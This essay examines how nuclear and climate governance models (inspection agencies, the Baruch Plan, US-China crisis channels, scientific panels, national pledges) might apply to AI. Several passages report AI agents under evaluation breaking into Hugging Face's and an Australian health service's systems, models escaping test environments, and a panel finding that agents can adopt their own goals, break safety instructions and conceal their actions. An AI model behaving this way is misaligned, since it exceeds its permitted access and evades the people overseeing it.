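In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most are useful or mixed, but a black one would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. The "default" is a world much like today's, with limited policing, weak global governance and people who have many different motives. Bostrom describes several ways in which a technology could make such a world vulnerable:

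| Type | What makes it dangerous | A possible AI case |
|---|---|---|
| "Easy nukes" | A few people can cause mass destruction cheaply | A model helps a small group to make a pathogen |
| "Safe first strike" | Powerful actors can devastate others and have reason to do so | A state with a large lead attacks before it loses it |
| "Worse global warming" | Very many actors each have reason to do a little damage | Competing firms each give their agents slightly less supervision |
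| "Surprising strangelets" | The technology carries a hidden risk of disaster | A developer loses control of a model during training |

In a thought experiment, Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb by passing a current through metal between sheets of glass. Bombs need scarce materials instead, which is as much luck as good policy.

A technology with enough uses could justify both the nuclear and the climate comparison, though policy makers have tended to treat them as rivals. The two dangers would still need different remedies. Suppose a billion people use a model that could help to cause mass deaths, and one in ten million of them wants to. A protection that stops 99 per cent of those 100 people still leaves one, who may be enough. If the harm comes instead from millions of firms each supervising their agents too little, a rule that removes 99 per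 cent of it almost solves the problem. Bostrom accordingly links danger from a few individuals to preventive policing, and danger from many small harms to stronger global governance. He recognises that policing tight enough to catch everyone would require surveillance with serious dangers of its own.

Nobody has shown that AI is a black ball of any kind, and Bostrom's categories don't include probabilities. A single model may also be harmless on one row of the table and dangerous on another. There may be other places to intervene. Someone with a model's design for a pathogen still has to make the pathogen, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders.

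### What the two camps share

The sharpest contrast with the normal-technology view came from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence soon follows. Later that year, its authors wrote a joint essay with Narayanan and Kapoor in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They had looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

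They all thought that AI would behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply, and that events would not be normal at all if strong AGI arrived within a decade. They expected models to match experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, but thought models might still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029. They agreed that nobody had solved alignment, the problem of training AI to act on people's values and expectations. They therefore wanted people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not to give current ones autonomous control of critical systems. They also supported independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

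They disagree about how fast AI could improve itself. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the *AI 2027* team at AI Futures, expects a self-improvement loop to begin within 2 to 10 years and to overturn most claims about what AI can't do. In the joint essay, three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor think the loop would run into a shortage of real-world data, and they expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least fifty years.

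This also changes what each side would rely on for safety. Narayanan and Kapoor put considerable weight on controls outside the model, such as limits on what it can access. *AI 2027* agrees for weaker systems but expects such controls to fail once AI is well beyond human ability, so it treats alignment as essential.

Narayanan and Kapoor originally offered "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. The description has matched AI's effects on the economy fairly well, but it fits less well with cases where models have broken out of their test environments. The prediction depends on whether the slowest human steps in research limit how much the whole process can speed up. Governments can demand evidence on that question before it is settled, since people on both sides want companies to publish more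 of it.

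## Institutions modelled on nuclear and climate governance

If AI companies publish more evidence, someone has to check it and someone has to act on it. Designers of AI institutions have borrowed five models for this from nuclear and climate policy: an inspection agency, international ownership of dangerous plants, crisis channels between rivals, a scientific panel, and national pledges that governments raise over time. These models require very different commitments from governments, ranging from a telephone line that costs almost nothing to the international takeover of an industry.

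### Hatz's defence of the nuclear comparison

Many critics reject nuclear models because AI is too different. Hatz, in the 2025 review of 43 works, replies that most uses of the comparison don't need the two technologies to be closely alike. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language work that draws on nuclear history, strategy or institutions for lessons about AI, and followed up the reference lists. To qualify, a work had to engage with a nuclear case or theory and make recommendations for AI. The 43 works address four problem areas:

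| Problem area | Nuclear material | Example of a lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a technology | The years from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first plans for control | A crisis can briefly make radical proposals acceptable |
| International security | Deterrence and arms races | Safety research can raise risk if it leads developers to deploy immature systems sooner |
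| International institutions and agreements | The IAEA and arms control treaties | Inspectors may do better to check chips than software |
| Domestic safety regulation | Reactor licensing, liability and incident reports | Developers should have to show that risks stay below a set level |

Hatz finds that these researchers take from nuclear history concepts for analysing rivalry, warnings about what will fail, and precedents that make bold proposals respectable. The selection of works favours this conclusion, because it would have excluded a scholar who examined the comparison and found nothing to recommend. The review is good evidence of how researchers use nuclear history, but it can't show how often that history misled them.

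Hatz is right that an analogy can supply concepts and bold options even when the two cases have little in common. Analysts can learn from a concept that fits badly, provided they notice that it does. The physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to put atomic energy under international control. Serious people can therefore propose something similar for AI, though his example is no evidence that it would work.

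A difference between nuclear technology and AI may be reason enough not to copy a nuclear policy that succeeded. But the failure of a nuclear policy is a warning for AI only if whatever caused it also applies to AI.

A warning about secrecy passes this test. Hatz describes Ord's 2022 study of how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project. Ord concludes that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first bombs, key ideas about AI would leak and rivals would stay close behind. A developer that postponed safety research until just before it built powerful AI would therefore have very little time for it. The Manhattan Project's secrets leaked because people who knew them passed them on, and AI laboratories employ people who could do the same. Thieves can also copy a model's weights, so the warning is probably stronger for AI than for the bomb.

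### An inspection agency

The IAEA is still the favourite model for international AI governance. When an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, he called for an international institution and gave the IAEA as an example, according to Horowitz and Kahn's article in AI Frontiers.

IAEA inspectors check whether states keep their promises, but the agency cannot punish violations itself, so it needs another body to refer them to. Its board can report a state to the UN Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006.

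Most International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections take place in countries without nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige the five recognised nuclear powers to accept inspections, and they choose which of their civilian sites to open. An AI agency would have to begin with the United States and China, which have the leading developers. Both are among those five powers and could veto a penalty in the Security Council. The IAEA has mainly checked weaker states, so its record is poor evidence that inspectors could restrain the strongest ones.

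Treaties between the superpowers are a closer precedent. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had made a banned missile whose first stage looked much like that of a permitted one, so American inspectors spent years at the factory gates checking what came out. Hickey's 2024 study of this treaty argues that any AI agreement will likewise need a technical way to tell permitted systems from restricted ones. Telling them apart is harder for AI, because two models can be the same size, run on the same chips and differ only in their training.

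Hatz lists several other common objections to an "IAEA for AI": the agency's own trouble with enforcement, the speed of AI development, the role of private companies and the lack of agreement about the danger. Speed may be the hardest of these to overcome. The IAEA opened 12 years after Hiroshima, the treaty that gave it most of its work came into force after 25 years, and its stronger inspection rules came after 52 years.

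None of this rules out inspection on a smaller scale, which would include verifying where the chips are and what they are being used for. Another article in AI Frontiers, *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, suggests that the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. That would avoid the wait for new chip technology, but the auditors would see commercial and military secrets, and someone would still have to write the rules they were checking compliance with.

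### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to hand its most dangerous nuclear plants to an international owner. The idea came from the Acheson-Lilienthal report, which advisers led by David Lilienthal wrote for Dean Acheson at the State Department. They argued that inspection alone would fail, because if every country could enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to guess what each one meant to do with it.

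The report proposed that an international authority control the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant, while countries kept the safer work. Any enrichment plant run by a country would then break the rules, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that a government that seized the plants on its territory would not gain a large lead.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN that June. Baruch added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come first. In December ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and it never took effect.

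Researchers disagree about why the Baruch Plan failed. In Hatz's summary, Zaidi and Dafoe blame growing Cold War tensions, fears for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They therefore warn against AI proposals that lock in one country's lead. They also point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb.

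That warning is sound if unequal terms caused the failure. But in August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and he might have refused any plan that opened Soviet territory to foreigners. In that case fairer terms would not have prevented the failure, and the lesson would be to wait until both rivals have more to lose. This case can't settle which lesson is right because the failure has several possible causes, and Zaidi and Dafoe themselves note the difficulty of learning from a single example.

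Even if the Baruch Plan failed because of its terms, that warning applies to some AI proposals more than others. China's best models are only months behind American ones, so a limit on capability that bound both countries equally would lock in a fairly small lead. The American advantage in chips is larger, so a club that denied chips to non-members, as "Chips for Peace" proposes, would look more like the Baruch Plan to Beijing.

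The nuclear analogy applies best to AI in the dispute over who should disarm first, because that dispute came from distrust and had little to do with the technology. Whoever acts first in a staged agreement takes the same kind of risk, including a government that opens its AI laboratories before its rival does.

International ownership of AI would face a further obstacle that Baruch did not. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whom Hatz also reviews, revive the idea of international control for new technologies, and researchers have discussed an international monopoly on computing resources. If only an international authority could own a very large cluster, inspectors would not have to judge what a cluster was for, which is the advantage Lilienthal's group wanted. But the US government already controlled the plants it offered to transfer in 1946, and there was no civilian nuclear industry. Private companies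 own today's clusters and use them to serve ordinary customers, so the authority would have to take over much of the world's cloud business. There may well be a good case against international ownership of AI, but it rests on this difference rather than on the Baruch Plan's failure.

### Crisis channels between Washington and Beijing

A crisis channel does not require measurable material or inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed that ordinary diplomatic messages were too slow. Lawfare recounts that the Soviet embassy in Washington had until then depended on a telegraph company's messenger.

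China and the United States agreed on a similar arrangement for AI in September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed it to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September, but chip export controls were not up for negotiation (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026, published before Beijing had replied). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, both governments announced regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

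*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called the U.S.-China talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government called them an "AI Dialogue". The difference is less alarming than it looks, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, does not count these measures as arms control, because they include no enforcement or verification and restrain neither country's research. Lonergan compares them to the voluntary steps that Washington and Moscow took in the Cold War to make their actions clearer to each other. Their limited scope makes them easier to accept, because neither government has to give up an advantage or trust the other with its secrets.

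A crisis hotline works only if the other government answers it. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* lists occasions when existing lines between the two countries failed. Calls went unanswered after American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a mid-air collision near Hainan Island in 2001. The line between the two defence ministries needs 48 hours' notice, and China did not use it during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. A commentary in War on the Rocks likewise finds that Beijing rarely uses such links in a crisis, whereas the Soviet Union did use them. The American–Soviet hotline is therefore a less useful precedent than the poor record of American–Chinese ones.

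Regular meetings have done better. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* takes as its model the talks that the US and Chinese armed forces hold on safety at sea. It concludes that the two governments can keep a dialogue going if they meet regularly, stick to a narrow subject and both find it useful. Who attends also matters. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the Americans sent technical experts to the May 2024 AI talks in Geneva, while the Chinese sent mainly political and foreign policy officials.

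By mid-November, neither the US nor China had said publicly who would staff their new channel, what counted as an incident or what should follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Christopher LaRoche, cited in the article, fears that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

It is difficult to define which AI incidents countries should report to each other. Suppose American AI agents get into outside systems 200 times a year, and two of those systems are Chinese networks where the intrusion looks like espionage. If Washington reports all 200, Beijing may overlook those two and will learn a good deal about the weaknesses of American agents. If Washington reports only cases of serious damage, it may omit both, because an intrusion can look like espionage without damaging anything.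 Requiring each side to report any intrusion into the other's territory would cover both cases with far fewer reports.

Governments also know when they have launched a missile, but they may not know what a company's model has done. The developer would usually have to notice the incident and tell its own government before that government could contact Beijing. A crisis channel for AI therefore depends on domestic rules for reporting incidents, which the nuclear hotline did not need.

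In November the two leaders met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two countries had already agreed in 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement covers far more decisions, many of them routine, and neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). In September, experts had made narrower proposals that would be easier to define, including putting nuclear systems off limits and requiring human control over major cyberattacks (The Jerusalem Post, *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*).

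### Sharing safety techniques with a rival

Rivals have sometimes gone further and helped each other prevent accidents. American nuclear weapons have locks (permissive action links) that stop anyone from arming a bomb without the right code. In the 1960s American officials let the Soviet Union know about the idea, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. But when China asked for help with such locks in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about weapon design.

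Jeffrey Ding, who co-wrote the study of electrification and armies, examined why American efforts to share nuclear safety techniques with the Soviet Union, Russia and China succeeded or failed. According to Hatz's summary of this 2024 study, the outcome depended on how complex the technique was and how much the two sides trusted each other. A simple technique can be shared in a speech, but a complex one requires engineers from both countries to work together, and each side risks exposing sensitive details of its systems.

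The same distinction probably holds for AI, because it depends on what engineers must reveal rather than on any property of uranium. A developer could tell a foreign rival, without giving anything away, that it tests agents on a network with no outside connection. But explaining how it detects an agent that is hiding its actions might require describing the agent's training, the monitoring software and the cases the software misses. A rival could use the training details to build better models and the missed cases to attack the developer's. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in EconoTimes, expects cooperation to start with limited exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, which fits Ding's findings.

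Safety methods are easier to share for AI than for warheads because AI researchers publish many of theirs. A Chinese laboratory can adopt an American technique without any government's permission, so governments need to negotiate only over what companies keep private. But a method for keeping a model under control can also make it more useful to customers, so companies have a commercial reason to hold back some of the techniques that would most improve safety.

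### Scientific panels

The IPCC has completed six full assessments since 1990, five to nine years apart. It relies on a large published literature that outsiders can check, and on governments that accept its summaries because they helped approve them. The slow schedule does little harm to the science because the basic physics stays the same and, at today's rate, seven years of emissions add roughly 0.13°C of warming.

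The UN General Assembly founded an AI counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change on 26 August 2025, through its *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The panel's 40 members serve from February 2026 to February 2029 and publish an annual report, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. Their preliminary report came out in July 2026 and covers seven areas, from the science of AI to culture and child safety. Days later, all 193 UN members could discuss it in Geneva at the first session of a new Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

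The International AI Safety Report is an older project that does similar work to the UN panel. It grew out of Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, also chairs the report. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates in autumn 2025.

Even an annual report, which is frequent for an international panel, is slow relative to AI progress. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, a report that stops taking evidence six months before publication will describe models with about a third of the time horizon of those available when it comes out. By the next annual report, the horizon will have grown another tenfold. According to Xinhua, the UN panel itself warned that conclusive evidence may arrive too late for governments to use.

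Shorter reports can close some of the gap. The panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026. It covered an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By contrast, the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming took almost three years from request to publication.

The findings in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) are more careful than its title. The immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The more serious concern was that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

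But a panel that publishes an unedited brief within weeks can hardly ask every government to approve it line by line, so governments will find it easier to ignore. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations article that such panels need both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and weaken without a balance between them. The IPCC builds legitimacy through a procedure that takes years, whereas the AI panel may have to earn it by being right early, which is riskier.

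The credibility of the UN's AI panel is also under attack. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports close links between the panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses. A panel on AI can't easily avoid such ties, because much of the expertise is in the industry or depends on its money. Much of the evidence is also in the industry, so a panel that relies on published work will miss what developers know about unreleased models unless it gains some right to ask them.

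A July 2025 draft of the founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), excluded military AI from the remit of both the UN's AI panel and its dialogue. The exclusion may have made agreement easier, but it leaves military AI, the danger that most resembles the nuclear case, to talks between the United States and China.

The case for copying the IPCC is still fairly strong, because a scientific panel needs neither a treaty nor a common unit of harm. It can tell governments which disagreements are about facts. Climate history gives less reason to expect governments to act on its findings, since the Paris Agreement came 25 years after the IPCC's first assessment.

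### National pledges

The Paris Agreement let each country set its own target, which brought in countries that would not accept limits set by others. Each new target should go further than the last. Every five years, governments add up the targets and compare them with the shared temperature goal. The first of these stocktakes ended in 2023 and showed that the targets fell well short. Expected warming has fallen since 2015, but cheaper clean energy explains some of that, so nobody can say exactly how much the pledges contributed.

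Companies have come closer than countries to a pledge system for AI. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish their rules for judging when a model's risks become intolerable. The deadline was the next summit, in February 2025. Most of the large American developers published something by then, but several other companies did not.

Without a unit for measuring AI risk, governments could pledge procedures instead of quantities. A country might promise first that its developers will test every frontier model before release, then that outsiders will do the testing, and later that no model that fails may be sold. Other governments could check whether each step had happened, but they couldn't add the promises up. A stocktake would therefore show which countries had kept their promises, but not whether the promises together were enough.

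Governments would also have trouble identifying whose pledge mattered most. If nine developers each created a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe every year and a careless tenth created a 10 per cent chance, the combined annual risk would be about 18 per cent. Halving the risk from all nine careful developers would reduce the total to about 14 per cent, while halving only the tenth's would reduce it to about 13. In climate negotiations, large emitters' pledges also matter most, but negotiators know which countries those are. Nobody can confidently rank AI developers by the risk they create, and the careless one may be the least willing to pledge.

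A climate-style five-year round of pledges would be too slow for AI. Pledges written in late 2021 would have predated ChatGPT and gone unrevised until late 2026. An annual round is feasible for simple procedures, and it could follow the UN panel's report. Even then, pledges only work if breaking one is embarrassing or otherwise damaging, and a government that believes it is in a race may not be easily embarrassed.

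### What sector regulators would leave uncovered

Horowitz and Kahn would put less effort into any of these institutions. In AI Frontiers they point out that nearly every area where people might apply AI, from bank loans to weapons testing, already has a governing body. They would update those bodies and look to standards organisations for models. Their examples include the US Food and Drug Administration, the UN agencies for civil aviation and telecommunications, and the Law of the Sea treaty. They worry that work on an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from these more practical solutions.

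For AI in ordinary products, this is good advice. Medical regulators already know how to recognise a safe diagnosis, and bank regulators know how to recognise unfair lending, so neither needs a theory of superintelligence. The approach also suits a general-purpose technology because each sector can set rules in proportion to its own dangers, much as electrical codes did for buildings.

Sector regulation works less well before there is a product. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they were still under evaluation, so no sector had yet adopted them. In June 2026 another OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during what EconoTimes describes as an internal training and evaluation exercise. A health regulator can control which AI tools hospitals buy, but it has no authority over how an American company trains its models. Sector regulators also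 would not see a model that a developer uses only for its own research.

One of Horowitz and Kahn's examples is the Food and Drug Administration, which oversees trials of a new drug before anyone may sell it. A similar regulator could supervise the testing of AI models, but it would then be regulating AI developers as a separate industry, which goes beyond updating the rules for hospitals and banks. Several works on domestic regulation in Hatz's review recommend a similar arrangement, in which a single outside body audits developers or responds to incidents, and developers decide in advance which events they must report.

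A national regulator can't supervise developers abroad, and the aviation model would only partly solve this problem. The UN's aviation agency sets standards that its members enforce, and a country can refuse to let foreign airlines land if it considers them unsafe. It could similarly block a foreign company's AI service, but not an open-weight model that its citizens have already downloaded, or an AI agent that breaks into its computer systems from another country.
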